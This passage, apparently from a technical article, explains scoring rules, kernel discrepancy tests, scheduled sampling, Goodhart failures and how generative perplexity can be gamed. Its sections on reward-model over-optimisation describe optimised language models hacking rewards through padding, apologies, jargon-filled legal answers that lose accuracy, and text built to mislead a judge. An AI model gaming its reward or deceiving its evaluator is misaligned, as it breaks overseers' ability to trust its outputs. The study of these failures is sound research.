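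Waghmare and Ziegel show that a rule of this kind is strictly proper exactly when no two distributions have the same average features. The variogram score, one of their examples, does not meet this condition. It compares the differences between the components of a forecast, such as the temperatures in several cities, with the observed differences. A forecast that is ten degrees too high in every city has all the differences right, so it gets the same score as a correct forecast.

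The Brier score, like log loss, is a strictly proper rule. It adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes, counting the outcome that occurred as 1 and the others as 0. For the tea model it equals $0.5 + (1-a)^2$, which is smallest at $a = 1$. At $a = 0$ it is 1.5, whereas log loss is infinite.

To score whole texts, however, the Brier score needs the probability of every possible text. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, explain that log loss is the only strictly proper rule that depends solely on the probability of the observed outcome, which is why developers can compute it for long texts. They apply the Brier score to one token at a time, which requires a sum over only the vocabulary. The total is still strictly proper, because a model with the right next-token probabilities after every prefix also has the right probabilities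 for whole texts. They report that switching to this loss improved translation and summarisation, including for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

Next-token prediction also shows why the counting argument does not apply to likelihood. After "hot", people always write "tea", and the model does so with probability $a$. Matching the frequency of "tea" after each first word gives $a = 1$, while matching only its overall frequency does not determine $a$. Next-token training in effect matches a separate set of averages for every prefix, and longer texts have more prefixes.

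### When likelihood and matching are the same condition

In one important class of models, matching a few averages and maximising likelihood are the same thing. These models start from a fixed distribution $Q_0$ and reweight it by an exponential:

$$Q_\theta(x) = \frac{Q_0(x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_x Q_0(x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x)}$$

The parameters $\theta$ say how strongly to favour each statistic, and dividing by $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The set of all such distributions is an exponential family, each member is an exponential tilt of $Q_0$, and the components of $\phi$ are its sufficient statistics. The log loss of a member on human text, the slope of $\ln Z$ and the slope of the log loss are

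$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\ln Q_\theta] = -\mathbb{E}_P[\ln Q_0] - \theta\cdot\mathbb{E}_P[\phi] + \ln Z(\theta)$$

$$\nabla \ln Z(\theta) = \sum_x \frac{Q_0(x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x)}}{Z(\theta)}\,\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{Q_\theta}[\phi]$$

$$\nabla\left(-\mathbb{E}_P[\ln Q_\theta]\right) = \mathbb{E}_{Q_\theta}[\phi] - \mathbb{E}_P[\phi]$$

The slope of the log loss is zero exactly when the model's averages equal the human ones. The log loss is also convex in $\theta$, so it has no false minima, and a member of the family that matches the averages has the lowest log loss in the family. Huszár's passing remark that minimising $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ "corresponds to moment matching" is exact in this setting.

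Matching statistics and maximizing likelihood give the same best member of a family, but that member is the true distribution only if the family contains it. For example, if the four two-word texts have equal starting probabilities and $\phi$ again records "hot" and "tea", the exponential splits into one factor for each word, so the two words are independent under every member of the family. The member with the right frequencies has $a = 1/2$. It is also the maximum likelihood solution, with a log loss of 1.386, but half of its outputs are wrong.

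Suppose the developer adds a statistic that is 1 for "hot tea" and "iced coffee" and 0 for the other two texts. If its weight is $\theta$ and the other weights are zero, then $a = e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$. A weight of 5 gives $a \approx 0.993$ and a log loss of 0.700, close to the minimum of 0.693. The family never reaches $a = 1$, because an exponential is never zero, but increasing $\theta$ brings $a$ arbitrarily close to 1.

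The last layer of a neural language model, which turns features into token probabilities, is an exponential family in its parameters for each prefix. The model as a whole is not, because training also changes the features that the hidden layers compute. If the last layer includes an adjustable offset for every token and training reaches the minimum, the same calculation shows that the average probability the model gives to "was", over all positions in its human training text, equals the actual frequency of "was". Log loss therefore matches word frequencies, but only after human prefixes. A model trained this way can still overuse "was" in its own text, as Rosmine's did.

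### Maximum mean discrepancy

If a few statistics are too few, a developer can try to use infinitely many. Maximum mean discrepancy makes this possible, because it never requires anyone to write the statistics down. It starts from a kernel $k(x,y)$, a similarity score that equals the inner product $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(y)$ for some feature map. With $x, x'$ drawn independently from human text and $y, y'$ from the model,

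$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)] = \left\|\mathbb{E}[\phi(x)] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(y)]\right\|^2$$

The feature vectors on the right can be infinitely long, but the averages in the middle can be computed from pairwise similarities alone. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) also describes MMD as the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, over all functions in a certain class, which is why it is called the maximum mean discrepancy.

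A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\|u-v\|^2/2\sigma^2}$ for vectors $u$ and $v$, has this property. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) notes that the linear kernel, which is the plain inner product, lacks it because it compares only the means. A polynomial kernel of degree two also compares the variances, but according to Gretton and colleagues, it can't distinguish distributions with the same means and variances.

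In the tea example, let the kernel count the words that two texts share. Two human texts share one word on average, since they are either identical or have nothing in common. The average is also one for two model texts, and for a human text and a model text, so $\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 1 + 1 - 2 = 0$ for every $a$. If the kernel is instead 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, it is characteristic, and $\mathrm{MMD}^2 = (1-a)^2$. This is also the amount by which the model's Brier score exceeds its minimum. They agree because the Brier score belongs to a family of scoring rules that come from kernels. Steinwart and Ziegel (2017), in *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces*, prove that these rules are strictly proper exactly when the kernel is characteristic.

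A Gaussian kernel needs vectors, so practitioners usually apply it to embeddings of the texts. The guarantee then covers only the distribution of the embeddings. Suppose an embedding depended only on the drink, so that "hot tea" and "iced tea" had the same vector. The model and the human writers would both produce the tea vector half the time, and MMD would be zero for every $a$, even though the kernel is characteristic. Zero MMD shows that the distributions of texts match only if different texts always have different embeddings. The energy score, a strictly proper rule for vectors based on the distances between them, has the same limitation when applied to embeddings.

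Real embeddings seldom give two texts exactly the same vector. But if an embedding puts a correct sentence and a subtly wrong one very close together, a model that generates the wrong one in place of the correct one increases the discrepancy very little. Developers have to estimate the discrepancy from a finite number of samples, so they may not detect such a small increase.

### What finite samples can detect

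Gretton and colleagues give a threshold above which an estimated MMD is evidence of a real difference. The threshold is about $4.9/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ texts from each source, a kernel with values between 0 and 1, and a 5% risk of a false alarm. In the tea example, with the kernel that checks for identical texts, MMD is $1-a$, so a model that gets 40% of its outputs wrong has an MMD of 0.4. With 100 texts from each source, the threshold is 0.49, and the test would usually miss this model. With 10,000 texts, the threshold falls to 0.049. The threshold is valid for any distribution, which makes it conservative, and Gretton and colleagues also provide more sensitive tests.

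No test can remove the problem entirely. Suppose a model stores $m^2$ real examples and prints them at random, and the tester takes only $m$ outputs. For text, this is the program from the previous section that prints stored human documents. If it stores a million documents and the tester takes 1,000, there is a 61% chance that no document appears twice, in which case the outputs are exactly like 1,000 new documents written by people. With 100 million stored documents, the chance exceeds 99%.

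A characteristic kernel can also give a tiny MMD between distributions that don't overlap at all. Steinwart and Ziegel prove that when the number of possible outcomes is infinite, every characteristic kernel has such pairs with an MMD arbitrarily close to zero. For a finite example, suppose that people choose evenly among a million texts, and a model chooses evenly among a million different ones. With the kernel that checks for identical texts, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is two in a million, so MMD is about 0.0014. The general threshold falls that low only with about 12 million texts from each side.

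Kernels that are not characteristic can therefore work better in practice. Gao and colleagues wanted to help users check whether a company that serves an open model has altered it, for instance by storing its parameters less precisely or adding a watermark. They compared several kernels on 50-token continuations of Wikipedia passages. The kernel that checks whether two texts are identical would detect any difference with enough samples, but a small sample may contain no identical continuations. A simple kernel that counts the positions at which two texts have the same token did best. With 25 prompts and an average of ten samples per prompt, it had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The researchers then used it to test 31 commercial services, and it flagged 11.

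For two-word texts, this kernel is the same as the one that counts shared words, so it gives zero in the tea example for every $a$. It makes a good test for changes such as watermarks and reduced precision because these tend to disturb the choice of token at many positions. The same quantity can still be a poor training objective, because minimising it would remove the differences that the kernel measures but could leave all the others.

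Some characteristic kernels need far fewer samples than others to tell two distributions apart. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) proposes choosing the kernel that maximizes the test's power on one part of the data, then running the test on the rest. Training a discriminator to classify text as human or generated takes this idea further.

### Scheduled sampling

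Training on a model's own outputs can also move it away from the true distribution, even when every term in the loss is a log loss. Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling in 2015 to stop errors from building up during generation. During training, the method keeps each token of a human text with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise replaces it with one the model generates. The model must still predict the next token of the original text. Training starts at $\varepsilon = 1$, which is ordinary maximum likelihood, and lowers $\varepsilon$ towards 0.

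Huszár works out what this does to texts of two tokens. With unlimited data, the model minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1\|Q_1) + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_1}\mathrm{KL}(P_{2|z}\|Q_{2|z}) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_1}\mathrm{KL}(P_2\|Q_{2|z})$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the overall distributions of the first and second tokens in human text, and $P_{2|z}$ is the distribution of the second token after the first token $z$. The last term contains $P_2$ instead of $P_{2|z}$ because the original second token is independent of a first token that the model generated. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 0, the best solution is the product of $P_1$ and $P_2$, so the second token does not depend on the first.

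With tea and coffee, the program might take "hot tea", replace "hot" with "iced", and still train the model to continue with "tea". When the model sees "hot", there is a probability $\varepsilon$ that the word is original, in which case "tea" always follows. Otherwise the original text could have been either one, and "tea" follows half of the time. The best prediction for "tea" is therefore

$$a = \varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{2} = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}$$

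At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a quarter of the outputs are wrong, and in the limit $\varepsilon = 0$, half are. The word frequencies are right throughout. Scheduled sampling is improper, since a model that started at $a = 1$ would get a better score by moving away from it. This is worse than a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, under which the true distribution is still one of the best solutions.

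This mistake comes from the training target, not from using generated prefixes. When the model has generated "iced", it should learn what people write after "iced", but the program trains it on what one person wrote after "hot". Comparing complete outputs with complete human texts avoids the problem.

Scheduled sampling nevertheless contributed to a winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning competition. Huszár speculates that training stopped before it reached the bad optimum, and that the improvement was partly luck. This is plausible, because his analysis mostly concerns the optimum, not the path training takes towards it. Variants are still in use. *AURAL* (2026), a paper on a speech language model, trains on each example twice, once with correct inputs and once with the model's own samples of them. The weight of the second pass rises from 0 to 1 over the first 500 updates, while the loss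 on correct inputs keeps its full weight, so training never approaches the limit $\varepsilon = 0$. The remaining bias depends on how much the samples differ from the correct inputs, since the original continuation still fits a sample that preserves the original's meaning.

### When the model cannot fit the data

Everything so far about strictly proper rules assumes that the model is able to represent the true distribution. If it is, Theis and colleagues note, most training methods give the same result with enough data. If it isn't, they can give very different ones. In their demonstration, the data came from a mixture of several Gaussians (bell-shaped clusters of points), and the model was a single Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. They fitted it by minimising KL divergence, MMD with Gaussian kernels, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of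 $P$ and $Q$ from an equal mixture of the two:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(P\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(Q\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right)$$

Minimising KL divergence gave a wide Gaussian that covered all the clusters, as expected from Huszár's argument. The other two measures gave a narrower one that fitted a single cluster well and missed the rest. A likely reason is that both measures have an upper limit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed $\ln 2$, so missing part of the data can increase it only by a limited amount.

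The tea example can also show this. Suppose a model is too simple to base its choice of second word on the first. It can choose both words at random, which produces all four texts equally often, or it can always write "hot tea". The table gives the value of each measure for both options, and lower values are better.

| Measure | Both words at random | Always "hot tea" |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on human text | 1.386 | infinite |
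| $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P)$ | infinite | 0.693 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| MMD², identical texts | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| MMD², shared words | 0 | 1 |

As with the recipes and contracts in the previous section, log loss favours the model that covers everything, and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ favours the one that is always right. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is exactly the same for both. MMD favours the random words with either of these kernels, but it favoured a single cluster in the experiment with Gaussians, so the choice of kernel affects which kind of error a developer gets.

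Waghmare and Ziegel likewise note that two strictly proper scoring rules can rank the same pair of imperfect models differently, even with unlimited data. Real language models are always imperfect, so proving that an objective is strictly proper doesn't settle which objective to use. A developer also has to decide which errors matter most for the intended use.

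## How does maximising a text score differ from matching its average?

Training to match a score's average stops raising the score once it reaches the average for human text, whereas training to maximise the score has no such stopping point. This matters because a score that at first rises with quality often stops doing so under heavy optimisation. There are several reasons for this, and stopping at the human average protects against only some of them.

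### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide the reasons into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose a judge's score for a text, $M$, is the text's quality $G$ plus a random error $\xi$ that averages zero. The top-scoring text out of 100 is probably good, but it probably also had a lucky error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of a text with score $m$ is

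$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=m] = \mathbb{E}[G] + \left(m-\mathbb{E}[G]\right)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}$$

If quality and scoring error have equal variances, a text that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average. Choosing the highest-scoring text still improves quality, but by less than the increase in score.

Extremal failure occurs when optimisation produces texts unlike those on which anyone checked the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model trained on answers where the longer one was always better. The model learns to score longer answers higher without limit, so a language model optimised against it writes answers that are longer than is useful.

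Causal failure can happen at ordinary lengths. Informative answers tend to be long, and readers like them because they are informative. Padding an answer adds length but no information, so it raises the score without improving the answer. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a reward model learned to give high scores to responses that contain apologies. Apologies may well have accompanied good responses in its training data, but adding one to a bad response doesn't improve it.

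In adversarial failure, someone with other goals exploits the measure. A spammer who knew which phrases a quality filter scores highly could get junk pages into a training set by filling them with those phrases. A capable language model could also write text designed to mislead its judge. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models, and current models are far stronger.

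### How the tails of the error decide the outcome

Whether selecting for a high score eventually does harm depends largely on how often the judge makes very large errors. Suppose half of all texts are good ($G=1$) and half are bad ($G=0$). A good text needs an error of $s-1$ to reach a score of $s$, and a bad one needs an error of $s$. If $p_\xi$ is the probability density of the errors, the odds that a text with this score is good are

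$$\frac{\Pr(\text{good}\mid M=s)}{\Pr(\text{bad}\mid M=s)} = \frac{p_\xi(s-1)}{p_\xi(s)}$$

The table gives the resulting probability that the text is good under three standard distributions of the error. The Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed, so very large errors are fairly common.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
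| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

If the errors in a score follow a normal distribution, their density falls faster and faster, so at high scores the extra unit of error that a bad text needs to match a good one becomes very unlikely. Under a Laplace distribution, the density falls by the same factor with every unit, so a higher score eventually stops helping. Under a Student-t distribution, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so an extreme score carries almost no information about quality. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same three outcomes hold for any quality measure with upper and lower limits, as long as the errors are independent of quality.

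El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study how well score and goal correlate among the top-scoring fraction of a large set in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. With normal errors, the correlation shrinks towards zero extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. With exponential errors and a bounded goal, it is exactly zero above some threshold, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. With power-law errors, it turns negative, which they call a strong Goodhart's law. In this last case, the average goal value rises as selection gets stricter, then drops sharply to its value without selection.

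They also give a rough rule for how strict selection can safely be when errors are heavy-tailed. If score and goal have a correlation of $\rho$ over all texts, selection should keep at least a fraction $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ of them. That means keeping at least the top 49% at a correlation of 0.9, and at least the top 14% at 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, a correlation of 0.99 allows selection as strict as about one text in 50 billion. Heavy-tailed errors are harmless when the goal has an even heavier tail, because an extreme score then usually comes from extreme quality.

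It is doubtful that a text score's errors are independent of quality, since a judge may well be more erratic on incoherent writing. Suppose the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for good texts and 2 for bad ones. A text that scores 2 then has a 67% chance of being good, but the chance falls to 45% at a score of 3 and 1.5% at a score of 5. Gui and colleagues prove that in such cases selection eventually favours whichever level of quality has the most variable errors, even if choosing at random would be better. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the average value of the goal falls without limit, although the errors have the same mean and variance at every level of the goal.

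Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence further and classify outcomes by what happens to the goal. A Goodhart effect is benign if the correlation disappears but the goal still reaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. The power-law case above is therefore only weak. When goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the effect is benign whatever their covariance. In their example of a strong effect, texts with a low goal tend to have large errors, and the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a developer can't judge the danger from the tail alone.

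### Over-optimisation of reward models

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall of quality in language models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They had it label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its labels. They then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 family against a small reward model and tracked the gold model's score.

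They used two methods. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's parameters. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the model alone, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. To compare amounts of optimisation, they took the square root of the KL divergence of the optimised distribution $Q$ from the original $Q_0$:

$$d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

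The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed a simple curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d)$$

Gao and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each method. The slope of the best-of-$n$ curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. This is a strong test of the formula, although $d$ rises only from 2.4 to 3.2 over this range.

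Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Optimisation improved the gold score less for a language model five times as large, and the score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues attribute the $\beta$ term, which causes the decline in gold score, mostly to extremal failure. Regressional failure with normal errors would slow the rise in gold score but never reverse it.

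One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With $n=10$, the winning answer was a sponge. With $n=100$, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score nearly four times the sponge's and a negative gold score. With $n=30{,}000$, it was a description of a pothole, which got a gold score of 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the sponge. The gold model is evidently also a proxy, and the experiment can't detect mistakes that the gold model shares with the smaller models.

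Developers usually add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the language model close to its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model writes some worthless text once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 1,000. Raising the text's probability to 1% adds about 10 to the average reward and less than 0.1 nats to the divergence.

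Kwa and colleagues looked for such tails in two open reward models. The rewards of randomly sampled texts mostly looked close to normally distributed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Giving the best one a probability of 1% would have taken about 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. These results suggest that the two models' errors are light-tailed, but don't prove it, because the researchers observed the rewards and not the errors.

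### What later experiments changed

Research since 2025 suggests that a decline in quality is common but not inevitable. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call their main theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows four outcomes under best-of-$n$: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. Gui and colleagues prove a more precise condition: the best-of-$n$ curve can't have more turning points than a plot of average quality against the rank of the score.

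They then tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all on the one programming task, the answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average. Accuracy with one reward model peaked at $n=2$ and fell 5.9 percentage points by $n=32$. Three others, including one with 340 billion parameters, already did worse than random choice at $n=2$, so even a very large reward model can reduce accuracy on a particular task. But $n=32$ corresponds to a divergence of only 2.5 nats, compared with 10 in the largest experiment of 2022, so the models that passed might still fail under heavier optimisation.

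Some researchers have tried to delay the peak. With the reward-model training method in *APLOT* (2025), the gold score rose over the whole range of $n$ tested, though that score again came from another reward model. Over-optimisation also affects methods without a separate reward model, and it can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). KL divergence is not a reliable warning sign. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes severe over-optimisation in a model with 2.8 billion parameters at divergences that did no such damage to models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion.

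Developers can find the peak if they know the true quality of a sample of answers. Khalaf and colleagues use such a sample to choose $n$, or how strongly a softer version of best-of-$n$ should favour high scores. In a simulation where the proxy was wrong only for the top 5% of answers, tuning the softer version gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-$n$ from about $n=50$ onwards. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. That fits these results, since the methods that find it all need measurements of true quality.

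### Training on n-gram overlap

Translation researchers met a milder version of the problem years before chatbots. They had long evaluated systems with BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences, or n-grams, a translation shares with a human reference. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes an attempt to train directly for a score of this kind. BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so the researchers rewarded a variant called GLEU. It counts the sequences of one to four tokens that the output and reference share, divides that count by the total in each, and takes the smaller result. If the reference is "the cat sat down" and the output is "the cat sat", all 6 of the output's sequences match, but the reference has 10, so the score is 0.6.

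The researchers first trained by maximum likelihood until the model stopped improving. They then maximised the expected GLEU score, estimated from 15 sampled translations per sentence, and kept a small likelihood term with a weight of 0.017. They stopped when BLEU stopped rising on separate test sentences. This second stage raised BLEU by 0.81 points for a combination of several models, but it barely improved people's impression of the translations in a sample of 500 examples. BLEU had stopped tracking quality, although nothing suggests that the translations got much worse. The likelihood term and the early stop may have prevented that.

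Rewarding overlap also discourages variety. Suppose 60% of translators would translate a sentence one way, and the other 40% would choose an equally correct translation that shares no words with the first. A model that copies these proportions has an average overlap of $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$ with a randomly chosen human reference. A model that always gives the majority's translation averages 0.6. Maximising the score therefore eliminates the other translation, even though every sentence is compared fairly with human work.

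### Length as a shortcut

Writing longer answers is probably the most familiar shortcut to a high reward. Lambert lists length bias among the unexpected difficulties of learning from human feedback. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments, optimised models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer legal questions. After training, its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. A score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98. Accuracy on 320 new questions fell by 43 percentage points, as 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The paper interprets the behaviour as strategic abstention, so the longer answers may not have caused the drop in accuracy.

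### What a stopping point changes

Matching would have limited the growth in length. If $f$ is the length of an answer, maximisation follows the slope of $\mathbb{E}_Q[f]$, which stays positive as long as the model can write longer answers. Matching reduces the squared gap between model and human averages, whose slope is

$$\nabla\left(\mathbb{E}_Q[f]-\mathbb{E}_P[f]\right)^2 = 2\left(\mathbb{E}_Q[f]-\mathbb{E}_P[f]\right)\nabla\mathbb{E}_Q[f]$$

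This is zero when the averages agree, and it changes sign if the model overshoots. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general point that typical outputs avoid extremal failure, while optimising too hard produces atypical ones. A human average is a target within the typical range.

However, only the average has to be typical. Suppose human answers average 200 words and a model's answers are all 100 words long. The model could match the average by adding 100 words of useful information or 100 words of padding to every answer. It could also leave 99% of its answers alone and write 10,100 words for each of the rest. Training produces whichever change is easiest to reach from the model's starting point, and padding is often easier to produce than information. Matching the average therefore does not protect against causal failure.

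When rewards have heavy tails, making an extreme text more likely can be the smallest change that matches the average. Suppose the human average is one point above the model's. Giving the earlier worthless text, with its reward of 1,000, a probability of 0.1% closes the gap with a KL divergence of about 0.006 nats. If the rewards of ordinary texts were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, closing the gap by favouring better texts would require 0.5 nats, more than 80 times as much. A penalty on KL divergence would therefore favour making the worthless text more likely. For matching to prevent extremal failure, the statistic should be bounded, or at least have light tails.

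In the translation example, two translators have an average overlap of 0.52 with each other. If the model wrote only the two correct translations, matching this value would recover the human proportions, as it did for the yes-or-no question. But a model that gave the majority's translation 87% of the time and gibberish the other 13% would also average 0.52, whereas maximising the overlap would remove the gibberish.

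Noise in a judge's scores does less harm when matching an average than when maximising a score. If the judge makes the same kinds of random errors on human and generated text, they shift both averages equally and cancel out. Systematic errors don't cancel, so if the judge overrates apologies, a model could match the human average with worse answers and more apologies.

Developers can stop at the human average without measuring quality, but quality may not peak there, and they often want text that is better than average. The language model in the 2022 experiments had already learned from human demonstrations, so the average reward of human answers was probably close to its starting point. Matching that average would have avoided the later decline in the gold score, but it would also have missed most of the initial gain. In the legal case, matching the length and citations of human answers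 would have kept the answers from becoming longer and more ornate, but a wrong answer can be as long as a right one and have as many citations.

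## How can meaningless text score well on generative perplexity?

A model's generative perplexity falls as its output gets a higher average log probability under a frozen language model, usually GPT-2-large. Researchers normally treat lower as better and don't set the average for human text as a target, so optimising this metric is score maximisation. A model can lower its generative perplexity by writing less varied text or nonsense that the frozen model predicts easily.

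### Why diffusion models need a substitute for likelihood

Generative perplexity is most common for diffusion language models, because nobody can add up the probabilities of all the routes to a text. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills in some of them at each step. If a text has 1,024 tokens and each can appear at any of 1,024 steps, there are about $10^{3082}$ routes. Continuous diffusion models move a long vector through a series of steps and then convert it into tokens. The probability of a text is the total probability of all the vectors that convert into it, and Franca and Tong point out that no formula gives this total. In LangFlow, a continuous model, the vector for a 1,024-token text has 786,432 components, according to Jiang and colleagues.

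Generative perplexity avoids the problem by scoring text sampled from the model, rather than using the model to score test text. It requires only these samples and a second model, the scorer, whose probabilities are easy to compute.

### Repeating one text is optimal

Let $G$ be the distribution of the model's texts and $R$ the scorer's distribution. Adding and subtracting $\ln G(x)$ splits the average negative log probability into two parts:

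$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[-\ln R(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[-\ln G(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\left[\ln\frac{G(x)}{R(x)}\right] = H(G) + \mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,R)$$

For texts of $L$ tokens, generative perplexity is the exponential of this sum divided by $L$.

$H(G)$ depends on the model, unlike the entropy term in log loss on human text, so a model can improve its score by varying its output less. The KL term does little to prevent this because it averages over the model's own texts, and so barely penalises leaving out kinds of text.

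In the earlier yes-or-no example, let the 80–20 distribution be the scorer. A model that copies it exactly has a generative perplexity of 1.65. A model that always answers "yes" gets a better score, 1.25, because its entropy is 0.500 lower and its KL divergence is only 0.223 higher.

The same is true of longer texts. The average of $-\ln R(x)$ can't be lower than its smallest value, which occurs at the scorer's most probable text, $x^*$. A model that prints $x^*$ every time reaches this limit. Franca and Tong also show that if a model prints $x^*$ with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise samples from the scorer, the logarithm of its generative perplexity falls in a straight line as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1.

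Subtracting $H(G)$ would remove the reward for repetition, but nobody can estimate $H(G)$ from a realistic number of samples. If 1,024 sampled texts are all different, the obvious estimate is $\ln 1{,}024 \approx 6.9$ nats, whether the model can write thousands of texts or billions.

### Four programs without training

Franca and Tong built four text generators using only counts of tokens and phrases in a corpus. Top-$k$ draws each token independently from the $k$ most common ones, in proportion to their frequency. Mirror generates the first half of a text the same way and then copies it to make the second half. Periodic lists the $k$ most common tokens in order of frequency and repeats the list until the text is long enough, so it produces the same text every time. Phrase bank joins five-token phrases drawn at random from the $m$ most frequent in the corpus.

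They compared these programs with twelve trained models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, using 1,024 texts of up to 1,024 tokens from each source. The table shows some of the results. Word entropy measures the variety of tokens within a text. The last column shows overlap with human text, using the measure that Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) introduced in *MAUVE*.

| Source of text | Generative perplexity | Word entropy | MAUVE |
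|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Plaid (diffusion, 1.3 billion parameters) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| Autoregressive transformer | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.925 |
| MDLM (masked diffusion) | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank-5000 | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 |
| Top-64 | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 |

Periodic-400 outputs a comma, "the", a full stop, "to", "of", "and", "a" and so on down the list of most common tokens, yet it scored better than eleven of the twelve trained models. Even tokens drawn at random from the 64 most common scored better than MDLM. On a second corpus, made of shuffled news sentences, a 64-token version of Periodic had a generative perplexity of 29.4, compared with 56.9 for human text and 72.1 for the best trained model.

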